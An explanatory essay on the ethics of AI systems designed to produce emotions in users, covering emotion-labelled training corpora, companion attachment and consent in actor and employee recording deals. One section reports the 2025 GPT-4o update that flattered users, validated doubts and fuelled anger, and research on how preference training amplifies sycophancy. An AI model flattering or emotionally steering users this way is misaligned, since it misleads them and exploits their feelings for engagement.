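# The ethics of AI systems designed to produce specific emotions in their users

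## What it means to design a system to produce a feeling

Some AI systems are designed to make their users feel something specific, such as comfort, amusement, attachment or fear. Causing a feeling in someone is called emotion elicitation, and the feeling that the designer intends or the instructions specify is the target emotion. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, a study from Spain, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) gave the chatbot inside a talking robot a topic, a role such as friend or psychologist, and an emotion to evoke in the user without naming it. The emotion was a blank in a template, so the researchers could fill in joy or disgust without changing the rest of the instructions.

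Comedians, nurses and salespeople set out to change how people feel, so trying to produce a feeling can't be wrong in itself. The hard part is working out which feelings a system may produce, by what methods, for whose benefit and with whose agreement.

### Recognising, expressing and eliciting

"Emotional AI" is a loose label for several abilities. Emotion recognition means inferring what a person feels from their words, voice, face or bodily signals. Expression means including signs of an emotion in the output, such as a sympathetic phrase or a cheerful voice, whether or not the system feels anything. Elicitation means producing an emotion in the user. Lubis, Sakti and colleagues (2017) made much the same distinctions in *Eliciting Positive Emotional Impact in Dialogue Response Selection*, though they called expression "simulation".

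*Predicting and Eliciting Addressee's Emotion in Online Dialogue* (Hasegawa, Kaji and colleagues, 2013) includes an example that shows how eliciting an emotion differs from recognizing or expressing one. Someone writes online that they have had a high fever for three days. A reply hoping they feel better soon elicits joy, while a reply saying "sorry, but you can't join us today" elicits sadness. Recognizing that the person is probably already miserable, or expressing regret with the word "sorry", doesn't determine how the reply will make them feel.

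A system can express sympathy without recognizing what its user feels. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, told one unhappy user that it was sorry to hear they were depressed. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program looked for keywords and rearranged the user's sentence around them. A safeguard that covered only emotion recognition would therefore not apply to ELIZA.

A system does not have to display the emotion it is trying to produce. Lubis and colleagues pointed out that sharing a person's anger may lift their spirits more than a cheerful reply would. Still, people tend to pick up the emotions expressed to them. In the recordings the researchers used, human operators played four characters in conversation with volunteers. Volunteers mostly stayed in pleasant, lively states when talking to cheerful Poppy. They moved towards agitated displeasure most often with angry Spike,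 and towards listless displeasure most often with sad Obadiah.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Infusing Emotions into Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, built a booking assistant that combines three functions. It classifies the user's emotion, picks one of five tones for its reply (neutral, compassionate, apologetic, enthusiastic or appreciative), and learns from a score that depends partly on how satisfied a simulated user is.

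### How researchers describe a feeling

Much of this research places feelings on two scales: valence, which is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal, which is how activated the person is. Joy has positive valence and fear has negative valence, while depression is low in arousal and rage is high. Excitement and calm are both pleasant but differ in arousal. Researchers often measure valence and arousal by asking people to rate their own feelings. In a typical example, *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), a study of a chatbot that talked to people about wildlife protection, had users rate from 1 to 9 how positive or negative they felt during the conversation and how high or low their energy was.

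Describing an emotion with two numbers, one for pleasantness and one for activation, leaves out a good deal. Fear and rage are both unpleasant and highly activated, but a frightened person is likely to act very differently from a furious one. Hasegawa and colleagues instead used eight named emotions: anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust.

A more awkward problem with valence as a goal is that it measures how pleasant a feeling is, not whether the feeling is good for the person who has it. Lubis and colleagues counted any rise in valence as a positive emotional change. By that measure, moving someone from despair to ordinary gloom is a success, which seems right, but so is soothing away a worry the person had good reason to feel.

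How long a feeling lasts matters as much as how pleasant it is. In *What are emotions?* (2005), the psychologist Klaus Scherer distinguishes several things that everyday speech calls emotions. In his account, an emotion is a short, fairly intense episode in which a person judges that an event matters to them, and their body, face, impulses and conscious feeling all change together. A mood is weaker and more diffuse, can last for hours or days, and often has no obvious cause. Love is closer to a lasting attitude than to an emotion. He also distinguishes interpersonal stances, such as warmth or coldness towards someone, which can arise spontaneously or be adopted strategically. A chatbot's friendliness fits the strategic kind fairly well.

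*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) defines attachment strictly, as a lasting bond in which unwanted separation causes distress. The person must also turn to the partner for comfort when threatened (a safe haven) and draw enough security from the partner to explore (a secure base). A close and rewarding relationship that lacks one of these features does not count as attachment under this definition.

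There is some evidence that companion chatbots, the systems that companies offer for friendship, romance or emotional support, pass that test. Users describe them as friends, confidants and romantic partners, according to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), and many download them because they are lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) finds the markers of attachment in companion use, and adds that companions also engage people's urge to give care, which most other attachment figures don't. *Generative Confidants* (2026) describes users mourning companions after software upgrades, and complaints on social media when OpenAI moved ChatGPT from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Grief is good evidence of separation distress but much weaker evidence of a secure base, and the same paper warns that attachment is easy to confuse with emotional trust.

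The distinction matters in practice because a bond and the quality of a relationship can move in opposite directions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment on relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a model invites a social bond. This behaviour raised users' sadness at the end of their weekly conversations by about 6 percentage points, even though the quality of the relationship declined over time. Sadness at a goodbye is only a stand-in for attachment and wouldn't satisfy the strict test on its own. But a company that checked only whether each chat was enjoyable could easily miss a growing attachment.

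### Purpose, means and by-product

Sometimes the feeling is the system's stated purpose. People buy horror games to be frightened and open calming apps to relax. Joke generators also fit this description, as do, roughly, the mental-health chatbots Woebot and Wysa. Since the user knows the aim and shares it, the ethical questions are mostly whether the product works and whether it stays within what the user agreed to. Someone who buys a horror game agrees to be frightened while playing, but that agreement probably doesn't extend to a month of bad sleep.

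In other systems the feeling is a means to an end, and it matters a great deal whose end it is. Feng and colleagues wanted satisfied users partly because satisfaction goes along with successful bookings, which are what the users came for. In the wildlife study, researchers asked users whether they felt sorry for the animals and could take the charity's perspective. The charity's aim of protecting animals may be excellent, but users may not have had that aim when they began the conversation. A company that uses warmth to sell subscriptions gains when the user feels wanted, whether or not the user gains anything, and that gap between their interests invites the charge of manipulation.

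Finally, a system may produce a feeling that nobody planned. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions in ways the company had not intended. Developers had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Automated tests looked good and trial users liked the model. OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off.

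Training a model on people's preferences can make it more sycophantic, but most of the sycophancy may come from earlier training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how the increase could happen. If the people rating a model's replies favour agreement, the scoring system learns to score agreement highly, and training against that score makes the model agree more. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. After the stage in which a model imitates example replies, its sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

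These were small models, and their preference training used different methods from OpenAI's, so the result doesn't overturn OpenAI's account of its own update. But it makes it harder to blame the users, because developers choose the example replies.

When a feeling is a by-product of a system, consent and disclosure are of little use, because a company can't ask permission for an effect it hasn't noticed. The ethical questions are closer to those about negligence, such as what the developer should have tested for, who was monitoring the effects, and how quickly anyone acted. If a company learns that its product leaves people flattered or angry and keeps it that way because they come back, it can no longer defend the feeling as a by-product, because it is using the feeling to retain users.

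A single product can produce feelings for several reasons. A lonely person may open a companion app for comfort, which makes comfort the purpose. The company may also need that comfort to persuade users to renew their subscriptions, and training may have added some flattery that neither the user nor the company asked for.

### The people involved

Most of the debate is about users, but these systems also depend on people who supply the emotions. A performer is an actor, improviser or employee whom researchers record expressing emotion for training data, like the operators who played Poppy and Spike. An annotator is a person paid to label emotional material, write emotional dialogue or rate a model's replies. Feng and colleagues, for example, had crowd workers label the tone of human operators' lines, with at least three workers judging each line. Other people supply emotions without either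 role. Hasegawa and colleagues collected 5.5 billion posts from about 770,000 Twitter users who were talking to one another.

The developer trains the model, and the company or institution that deploys it decides what it is for. Often these are the same firm, but in the Spanish robot study, OpenAI had developed the language model, while university researchers wrote the instructions and chose the emotion. When a user ends up distressed, it may be hard to tell which of them is responsible.

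### From ELIZA to companion apps

ELIZA was not designed to produce a specific emotion. Given "I am very unhappy these days", a program of its type can keep the words after "I am" and return "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" without understanding unhappiness. Weizenbaum had it imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. He thought users supplied the program's apparent understanding themselves, and that this preserved their "sense of being heard and understood". The effect was strong enough that IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* took its title from it.

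Affective computing got its name in 1995, when the MIT researcher Rosalind Picard proposed research on computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Much of the proposal concerned recognising emotions, but it also covered influencing them. One scenario in *Affective Computing* is a computer piano teacher that monitors the pupil's face as well as the playing, and is meant to maximise pleasure and interest while keeping distress low. The good feeling is a means to learning the piano, because frustrated pupils quit.

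Joke generators aimed at a single emotion, but in 2013 Hasegawa and colleagues built a reply generator that let its operator choose among eight. They inferred the emotion a reply elicits from what people wrote next. If someone answered a reply by saying they were happy to hear it, the researchers labeled that reply as one that elicits joy. They used such exchanges to adapt eight versions of the generator, one for each emotion. The results were modest. For 92 of 396 test messages, two human judges agreed that the reply was acceptable and would elicit the target emotion, compared with 74 for a generator with no target. The judges were also guessing how a recipient would feel, because the test included no actual recipients.

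Later systems made the user's feelings part of training. Feng and colleagues did this in 2024 with a user simulator, a model that stands in for the user. In *RLVER* (2025), a language model plays a person whose emotional state changes during the conversation. *RLVER* uses this state as an emotion reward, a training score that rises as the simulated user moves towards the target emotion.

Meanwhile, emotional chatbots became ordinary products. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj et al., 2025) discusses companion apps such as Replika, whose users reported grief and betrayal after the company removed features including erotic roleplay. General assistants have moved in the same direction, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. Choosing a target emotion has also become very easy. In 2013 it took billions of posts and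 eight adapted models, whereas the Spanish researchers used a short page of instructions to do this for a talking robot.

Designers can now aim at a feeling this easily, which raises the questions of whose recorded emotions made it possible and what the performers and annotators agreed to. How does training use changes in someone's feelings to change the model, and do real users feel what the designer intended? When does producing a feeling become manipulation? What would a user have to understand and accept beforehand, and does disclosure change anything once the conversation is under way? How much of this does the law already forbid?

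## How acted and labelled emotions become training data

A model that can sound sympathetic or look frightened has usually been trained on emotional speech, text or video that some people produced and others labelled by emotion. Such a labelled collection is called an emotional corpus. Four corpora from 2008 to 2021 show the main ways of building one, and the much larger collections behind today's voice and video systems mostly follow the same steps.

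Most emotion corpora record how a speaker felt or seemed to feel, which is enough for a model to learn to recognise or express emotion. A designer who wants a model to elicit an emotion needs to know how the listener felt afterwards, and very few corpora include that.

### From a scene to a labelled clip

In *IEMOCAP*, Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) describe how they turned acted scenes into data at the University of Southern California. In one scene, an actor plays a passenger who is furious because an airline has lost a new bag that cost over $150 and will pay only $50 for it. Another actor plays the employee who tries to calm the passenger.

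The team chose seven professional actors and three drama students and put them in five pairs, each a man and a woman. The pairs rehearsed three short plays, picked from more than a hundred, and improvised eight scenarios, including a friend's death and an engagement. For each scenario, the team assigned each actor an emotion: happiness, anger, sadness, frustration or a neutral state. One actor at a time wore 53 small markers on the face so cameras could track its movements.

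The team cut about twelve hours of recordings into 10,039 turns, stretches in which one person is speaking. They assumed that the emotion stayed constant within each turn, which is a simplification, but the average turn lasted only 4.5 seconds.

Busso and colleagues had three student annotators judge the emotion in each turn, rather than labelling it with the emotion that the scenario called for, because an actor may not convey the intended emotion and viewers may see a different one. The annotators watched each scene in order so that they knew what had come before. They picked from nine emotions plus "other", and could choose more than one. Two more annotators scored most of the turns from 1 to 5 for valence, arousal and dominance (how weak or strong the speaker seemed).

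Each training example pairs a clip of a few seconds with an emotion word. A recognition model learns to predict the word from the clip. A speech or animation model can learn the reverse, producing an angry voice or face when given the word "angry".

Neither task requires knowing how the other actor felt on hearing the line. The corpus also includes that actor's reply, so a researcher could study what tends to follow an angry remark. But the reply is acted too, so if the airline employee stays calm, it is because the actor is following the scenario.

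### Three annotators, one label

The annotators often disagreed. Busso and colleagues print the labels for eleven turns of the scene in which a woman tells a friend she is getting married. A turn gets a majority label only if one emotion has more votes than any other.

| What the three annotators chose | Number of turns | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| excited / excited / excited | 3 | excited |
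| happy / excited / excited | 1 | excited |
| happy / happy / excited | 1 | happy |
| happy / neutral / neutral | 1 | neutral |
| happy / surprised / surprised | 1 | surprised |
| happy / surprised / excited | 2 | none |
| excited / happy / both happy and excited | 2 | none |

Researchers often summarise this kind of agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Busso and colleagues don't calculate it for this scene alone, but it is easy to calculate by hand. The calculation requires one label per annotator for each turn, so excluding the two turns with a double label leaves nine.

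Three annotators make three pairs. All three pairs agree on each of the three unanimous turns, one of the three agrees on each of the four split turns, and none agrees on the other two turns. The average share of pairs that agree, over nine turns, is (3 × 1 + 4 × 1/3 + 2 × 0) / 9, or 0.48.

Of the 27 votes, 14 went to excited, 7 to happy, 4 to surprised and 2 to neutral. If annotators handed out labels at random in those proportions, two of them would match with a probability of (14/27)² + (7/27)² + (4/27)² + (2/27)², or 0.36. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

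κ = (0.48 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.19

Dropping the turns without a majority label nearly doubles kappa, to 0.36 for the remaining seven, although the annotators' labels are unchanged. Kappa also rises in the whole corpus, from 0.27 for all turns to 0.40 for those with a majority label. About a quarter of the turns, roughly 2,550, have no majority label, so training a classifier on majority labels leaves them out.

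One of the dropped turns is the emotional high point of the scene, when the woman announces "He proposed". One annotator heard excitement, another happiness and the third both, so the vote was a tie. Both annotators who used the scales gave the line the top score for pleasantness. The annotators disagreed only about which word to use for her delight. If happy and excited counted as one emotion, all four dropped turns would have a majority label.

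A third of the turns from the plays lack a majority label and are lost, compared with about a sixth of the improvised ones. Busso and colleagues think this is because characters in a play move gradually from one emotion to another. Majority voting therefore tends to remove mixed and changing feelings, leaving training data in which emotions are more clear-cut than the ones the actors performed.

The dataset's builders used majority voting for simplicity, noted that other researchers keep several labels per turn, and added valence and arousal scores partly to preserve what a single-word label leaves out. They also considered fairly low agreement between labellers, as measured by kappa, normal because people perceive emotions differently.

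### Written conversations

Annotators can't check what a performer felt, but writers can describe feelings they have had themselves. For *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2018), Rashkin, Smith and colleagues recruited 810 US crowd workers to create a corpus called EmpatheticDialogues. Each worker picked an emotion word, described a time they had felt that way, and then talked about it with another worker, who saw neither the word nor the description. The corpus contains 24,850 conversations, averaging just over four messages each, with 32 emotion labels. The researchers steered workers towards neglected labels to keep the numbers fairly even, so the corpus doesn't show how often people feel ashamed or jealous. To control quality, they checked random samples from the busiest workers and eventually capped how many conversations those workers could contribute.

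Each training example pairs the conversation so far with the listener's next reply, which the model learns to imitate. After this training, other crowd workers' ratings of one text-generating model's empathy rose from 2.31 to 3.25 out of 5, while the human listeners' own replies scored 4.19. These raters judged whether a reply showed understanding of someone else's feelings. The researchers didn't ask the original speakers whether they felt understood or felt any better. A model can learn from this corpus to recognise feelings in text and express sympathy, but the ratings don't show whether that sympathy helps the person receiving it.

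In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) asked people to label their own emotions. For their corpus, ESConv, one crowd worker helped another with a real problem, such as a breakup or trouble at work. Of 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, only 425 passed the training. Before each chat, the person seeking help chose from seven negative emotions and rated its intensity from 1 to 5. About three quarters of those seeking help were discussing a current problem. Help seekers rated the supporter's helpfulness after every two messages, and the intensity of their emotion again at the end. Supporters chose one of eight strategies, such as asking a question or giving reassurance, before writing each message, and these strategies also became labels.

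The average intensity of negative emotion fell from 4.04 to 2.14, a large drop for a chat of about 23 minutes. But this is a poor guide to how well such chats work in general, because Liu and colleagues selected for improvement. They kept 1,053 of the 2,472 conversations they collected, and normally required a fall of at least one point. In 130 conversations that met the other requirements, the ratings showed no such fall. The researchers concluded that most of these people had misread the scale and taken a high number to mean a good mood. They used the people's other answers to revise the ratings in 92% of these cases, and kept those conversations. They may well have been right, but some of the recorded relief is therefore their interpretation. The study also had no comparison group of people who simply waited 23 minutes.

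Selecting successes makes sense if the aim is to give a model good examples to imitate. But the training data then includes few well-meant replies that left someone feeling the same or worse.

The first models didn't learn from these ratings directly. Liu and colleagues trained the models to predict the supporter's next message, and used the ratings mainly to decide which conversations to include. Emotion rewards like the one in *RLVER* came later. Imitating supporters still helped. When people chatted with a model trained on ESConv and with the original model, they preferred the trained version's support in 73 of 100 comparisons and the original's in 20. ESConv remains influential enough that *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of emotional-support systems, separately surveys the work that uses it.

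Improv comedy produced a different kind of corpus. Improvisers follow a rule called "yes, and", which means they accept whatever their partner has just established and add to it. In *Grounding Conversations with Improvised Dialogues*, Cho and May (2020) wanted chatbots to do the same, because chatbots tended to repeat themselves or stall the conversation with replies like "I don't know".

According to USC Viterbi (2020), the engineering school where the two worked, Hollywood improv clubs didn't respond to Cho's requests for recordings, and the sound on recordings from acting classes was too poor. They settled on an improv podcast and paid crowd workers to transcribe each "yes, and" exchange they heard, which gave 10,959 pairs of lines. They then trained a classifier on these pairs, used it to find more in film scripts, and had workers check the results. This brought the corpus, SPOLIN, to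 26,435 pairs, most of them from scripted dialogue. An extended version that adds subtitles has about 68,000.

Two workers who labelled 90 samples for SPOLIN agreed fairly well about what counted as a "yes, and". Their two-annotator kappa was 0.74, far above what IEMOCAP's annotators reached for emotions. But the label marks a move in a conversation, and the data don't record whether it amused anyone. A model can learn from SPOLIN to be a livelier partner, which may amuse people. The same habit could be risky outside comedy, because a chatbot that accepts and builds on whatever its user says might be a bad confidant for someone with a false and frightening belief.

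### What voice and video systems use now

A system with a face also has to learn when to nod, where to look and how to listen. IEMOCAP's twelve hours are still in use, for example in *Spatiotemporal Emotional Synchrony in Dyadic Interactions* (2025), but newer collections are much larger. *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Meta built from 4,065 hours of paired conversation among 4,284 people. *DyaPlex* (2026), a model that generates speech and body movement in conversation, used 3,435 hours of it.

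Ordinary participants supplied about two thirds of the hours in Meta's corpus, responding to prompts such as a request to describe an unfair criticism. Actors improvised the rest. They acted out behaviour like bullying, which rarely happens in a studio and which Meta thought it could be unethical to inflict on ordinary participants. Meta's team wrote the early prompts by hand and generated later ones with one of its Llama language models. Meta calls the ordinary participants' conversations "naturalistic", but *Exploring Multimodal Turn-Taking Cues in Face-to-Face Conversation using Voice Activity Projection* (2026), which draws on about 400 hours of the corpus, cautions that they aren't equivalent to unprompted everyday talk.

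A small part of Meta's corpus is directly relevant to eliciting emotions because it links feelings to the behaviour that caused them. Participants went back to moments they remembered and described, in their own words, what they had been feeling and what had prompted it. In the instructions' example, someone takes offence because the other person yawned. Participants wrote 751 of these entries, covering about one of the corpus's 4,065 hours. Outside annotators, who had to infer the feelings, supplied 5,132 entries.

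For *EmotionDialogCN*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded 119 professional actors improvising 21,880 short scenes in Mandarin, about 400 hours, covering 18 emotions. GPT-4 wrote prompts that set the mood of each scene, and people reviewed them. The scene labels seem to come mainly from those prompts, which is close to the practice Busso and colleagues had rejected. Viewers independently judged the emotion in only 525 clips.

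Other builders collect existing video. *SpeakerVid-5M* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 8,700 hours of it for generating interactive human figures. *Face-to-Face* (Chu and Patel, 2026) uses 70 hours of Jimmy Fallon's talk show to teach an avatar to react to a guest. This footage shows one person reacting to another, but a host's job includes looking delighted, so some of the reactions may be acted.

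Nuance Labs says in *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) that its AI persona's face and voice come from one actress, who worked with the company to capture how she listens and reacts. The company argues that averaging many people mutes emotion and that optimising for a label produces a cartoon. Other companies commission recordings, with Meta using actors (through the firm Realeyes), Handshake using improvisers and xAI using its own employees.

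### Does acted emotion resemble felt emotion?

An actor playing anger may produce what audiences recognise as anger, which could differ from how angry people behave. Builders of acted corpora largely acknowledge this problem. Busso and colleagues accept that recognition models trained on simulated emotions perform much worse in real life, where emotions blend.

Busso and Narayanan (2008), comparing the scripted and improvised halves of IEMOCAP, defend acted recordings partly because natural ones bring ethical problems, a narrow range of subjects and a lack of control. Researchers could not ethically arrange a real bereavement in order to record it, for example. They also blame unrealistic acted emotion on the older acting tasks, in which people often read isolated sentences in a named emotion. They argue that experienced actors who respond to each other in a developing scene should come closer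 to real feeling.

Six of the IEMOCAP actors later labelled their own improvised scenes. Their labels matched the majority label 60% of the time, compared with 79% for the outside annotators. The comparison favours the outside annotators because their own votes decided the majority, but it still suggests that performers and viewers can see quite different emotions in the same few seconds. The viewers' label is probably more useful for training a model to come across as sad, but it could be badly misleading for training one to detect whether someone is actually sad.

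Acting training may bring posed expressions closer to felt emotion, but it may also exaggerate them. *Warsaw set of emotional facial expression pictures* used exercises based on the Stanislavski method, in which performers draw on emotional memories, so that a posed expression starts from something they have felt. *The impact of acting training on emotion recognition and expression*, a systematic review, includes an experiment in which actors' posed expressions were more intense than those of non-actors, so a model trained on actors may learn to exaggerate emotional expressions.

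Zheng and colleagues make the stronger claim that improvising lets their actors convey genuine emotion. They show that the mix of emotions in their corpus is close to the mix people report in daily life, and that viewers largely agreed about the clips they rated. Neither result shows that the actors felt anything, because the team chose the mix when it planned the prompts, and viewers can agree about even a convincing performance.

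This dispute matters most for systems that recognise emotions. It matters less for systems that elicit them, because an actor in a horror film can frighten the audience without being afraid, and a synthetic voice that copies feigned warmth may still comfort someone. Even if every performance were proven sincere, a designer would still lack data on how the audience reacted.

### What faces show, and whose labels they carry

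Even a sincere facial expression may not reveal which emotion someone feels. *When You're Smiling* summarises the classical view, which holds that each basic emotion has a core facial configuration and that people depart from it when they suppress a feeling or follow their culture's rules about showing it. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues published a well-known challenge to this view in 2019.

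In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau and colleagues (2021) tested the classical view on photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise went with even moderately reliable and specific facial movements. This is a problem for the classical view, since professional actors are the people most likely to know what an emotion is supposed to look like. Viewers' judgements of a photograph also depended on whether they saw the scenario with it.

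*Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) sets out an intermediate theory, in which parts of an expression show how someone is appraising a situation and observers infer the emotion from those appraisals. If this is right, faces are informative even though there isn't one face per emotion. Some feelings, including jealousy, envy and regret, seem to have no distinctive face, according to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*.

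If the classical view is wrong, a label on a clip records what certain viewers inferred in a certain context. Some dataset builders have allowed for this. IEMOCAP's annotators had the sound and the earlier dialogue, and the newer corpora record the body as well as the face, which is part of what Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) ask for in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* *The Complex Emotion Expression Database*, however, keeps only photographs for which at least half of the raters chose the intended emotion. This quality filter gives clear examples, but it probably also removes much of the variety that Le Mau and colleagues found.

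Campolo's *Labels and Emotions* describes a 1969 study in which the psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues asked people in several countries to match posed photographs to six emotion words. Everyone in the photographs was Caucasian. Agreement was generally high in the United States, Brazil and Japan and lower in Papua New Guinea, which the researchers attributed to language barriers and an unfamiliar task. Critics objected that a fixed list of words limits what people can answer. Campolo argues that the design suited machine learning very well, because a classifier also assigns each picture a word from a fixed list.

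It also matters who applies the emotion labels. Students at one Californian university labelled IEMOCAP, American crowd workers wrote EmpatheticDialogues, and Meta recruited native English speakers in ten American cities. Zheng and colleagues widened the range with actors from 27 provinces and municipalities of mainland China, but they acknowledge that a Mandarin-only corpus may not generalise to other cultures. The labels may suit users elsewhere, but to find out, a developer would have to ask those users how a comforting voice or a sympathetic face makes them feel.

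## What performers and annotators agree to

People who let a company record them acting frightened, tender or furious usually sign an agreement first, and it often covers much more than the recording session. The terms can differ widely, as three projects that collected such recordings for commercial AI show. Actors took part in one for a fee during a strike, employees supplied recordings for another as part of their jobs, and a third recruited improvisers online without naming the customer.

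### Actors during the 2023 strikes

From July to September 2023, while Hollywood's actors and writers were on strike, the London company Realeyes recorded actors for what it called an "emotion study". Realeyes mostly measures how viewers react to adverts. Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review obtained the job posting and a data licence agreement, so this case relies more on documents than the other two do. The Lowdown Blog's *Actors Were Paid To Train AI As They Were Striking To Limit* (2023) reprints Guo's article.

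One participant, a 28-year-old whom Guo calls T, spent two hours in a rented Hollywood studio in front of three cameras. He improvised from prompts such as "Share a sad story" or a request for a scene in which he was scared. The job paid $150 an hour for at least two hours. The posting described the project as research and promised that nobody would use an actor's "individual likeness" for commercial purposes. According to Quartz, it sought actors to help create "expressive avatars that can emote realistically within virtual environments". T did not learn that Meta was involved until he reached the studio, where he skimmed the licence and signed it.

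The licence makes Realeyes the owner of the data and lets Meta use, share and adapt it "irrevocably and in perpetuity". Meta may also make a template of a participant's face or voice, and may pass the data to outside researchers, whose later use of it Meta doesn't control. In return, Meta promises only that it won't use the data to build models that generate the participant's "specific face or voice" in a Meta product.

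Meta did not answer Guo's questions about what it would do with the recordings, and Realeyes wouldn't confirm that Meta had taken part. Realeyes suggested uses ranging from better digital media to tools for people with autism. It called the timing "an unfortunate coincidence" and denied that the licence contradicted its promises. Jessica, a background actor in New York, thought there was something exploitative about making this offer to people out of work. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital rights group EFF, called Realeyes "a commercial company doing commercial things" and doubted the promise about commercial use.

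### Project Skippy

In April 2025 Lily Lim, a lawyer at Elon Musk's company xAI, told a staff meeting that xAI was developing avatars for users of its chatbot Grok to talk to. To teach the avatars how people look and behave in conversation, xAI needed biometric data from its employees. Most of those employees were "AI tutors", who train Grok. The Wall Street Journal later reviewed a recording of the meeting and spoke to staff. Most of what follows comes from two summaries of its report, MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion* and The Hans India's *Elon Musk’s xAI Faces Backlash Over Biometric Data Use for Flirtatious Chatbot*.

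xAI staff recorded conversations and facial expressions for Project Skippy. They signed a form giving xAI a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, sub-licensable, royalty-free license" to use and distribute their likenesses. Neither summary mentions payment beyond wages. At the meeting, one employee asked whether xAI could later sell their likeness, and another asked the company to say for the record whether they could opt out. The project leader told them to contact the people listed on a slide. A week later, tutors received a notice that recording these sessions was part of their job. xAI responded to reporters with "Legacy Media Lies", according to Particle's *xAI Forced Staff to Surrender Biometric Data to Train 'Ani'*, a news aggregator's summary.

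In July xAI released Ani, an anime girlfriend whose instructions describe her as "codependent" and "always a little horny". MediaPost and The Hans India both present the staff recordings as training data for Ani. They may well be right, since Ani is an avatar for Grok users and appeared only three months after the meeting. But the Journal passage that MediaPost quotes mentions only "avatars", and a licence for avatars in general doesn't show which recordings were used for which character. Staff told the Journal that they grew more uneasy as Ani's replies became more sexual during development, and that they feared xAI would reuse their data elsewhere or that it would end up in deepfakes. Their unease is limited evidence of where their recordings went, because they may not have known.

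### Improvisers at $74 an hour

Handshake, a firm that supplies training data to OpenAI and other developers, advertised in early 2026 for actors and improvisers to work remotely for "one of the leading AI companies". Its *Improv Actor* listing offers $74 an hour to improvise scenes with other performers over video, starting from a light prompt and some notes on personality. Applicants must be able to shift between emotions "in a way that feels authentic and human". The listing does not include licence terms, so performers might not see them until a later contract.

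The listing also doesn't give a specific use for the recordings. Field (2026), in *AI companies want to harvest improv actors’ skills to train AI*, inferred from the wording that Handshake wanted to teach models to recognise or reproduce human tone and emotion, and heise online's *Actors to train AI in emotions* made much the same inference. Handshake declined to comment to Field, and nobody outside the project seems to know what the customer did with the scenes.

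Improvisers on Reddit also disagreed about the project's aim. One was sure it was AI-generated video, while another thought it was human conversation and had considered sabotaging the sessions. Others called the job dystopian. The pay may also be less than it looks. Field reports that rates on projects like this often fall after people sign up, and that workers compete for tasks that can disappear at any moment. heise online mentions accusations that Handshake has withheld some payments.

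### Was the consent any good?

Consent generally counts morally only if a person knows what they are agreeing to and is free to say no. Limits on reuse and a way to withdraw matter nearly as much for recordings, which can outlast both the job and the company.

| | Realeyes and Meta, 2023 | xAI, 2025 | Handshake, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the purpose | Research and avatars; Meta's role came out on the day | Avatars for Grok; no reported mention of romance | Not in the listing |
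| Freedom to refuse | Yes, but most acting work had stopped | Apparently none after the first week | Yes |
| Limits on reuse | No copy of the participant's own face or voice in a Meta product | None in the reported wording | Not in the listing |
| Way to withdraw | None, since the rights are irrevocable | None offered when staff asked | Not in the listing |

Realeyes told its actors more than the other two companies seem to have, but the key promise was ambiguous. T took "commercial" use to mean appearing in something like an advert. Realeyes told Guo that it used the word as businesses generally do, with no special definition. A promise about "individual likeness" also lets a company make money from everything else in the recording. T could therefore have read the posting carefully and still misjudged what he was giving away.

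Emily Poler, a litigator, questioned whether people can knowingly give up rights over technology that doesn't exist yet. Her objection may be too broad, because it would also apply to authors who sign away rights to future formats and patients who donate tissue for studies that nobody has designed. Medical donors, though, usually have an ethics committee to review each later study and can often withdraw what remains of their sample. The Meta licence requires similarly open-ended trust without either protection.

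The actors were freer to refuse than the xAI staff. Realeyes didn't cause the strike, and an actor who turned the company down was no worse off than before. The actor Maurice Compte fairly described the choice as "hurt now or hurt later", but people can freely accept a bad bargain. At xAI, the employer attached the recordings to jobs that people already had. Employees could refuse to sign only by risking those jobs, so their signatures are weak evidence that they agreed. Even if recording a conversation is just another task for an AI tutor, whose job is to supply training data, the licence goes beyond an employer's ordinary claim on someone's work because it continues after they leave.

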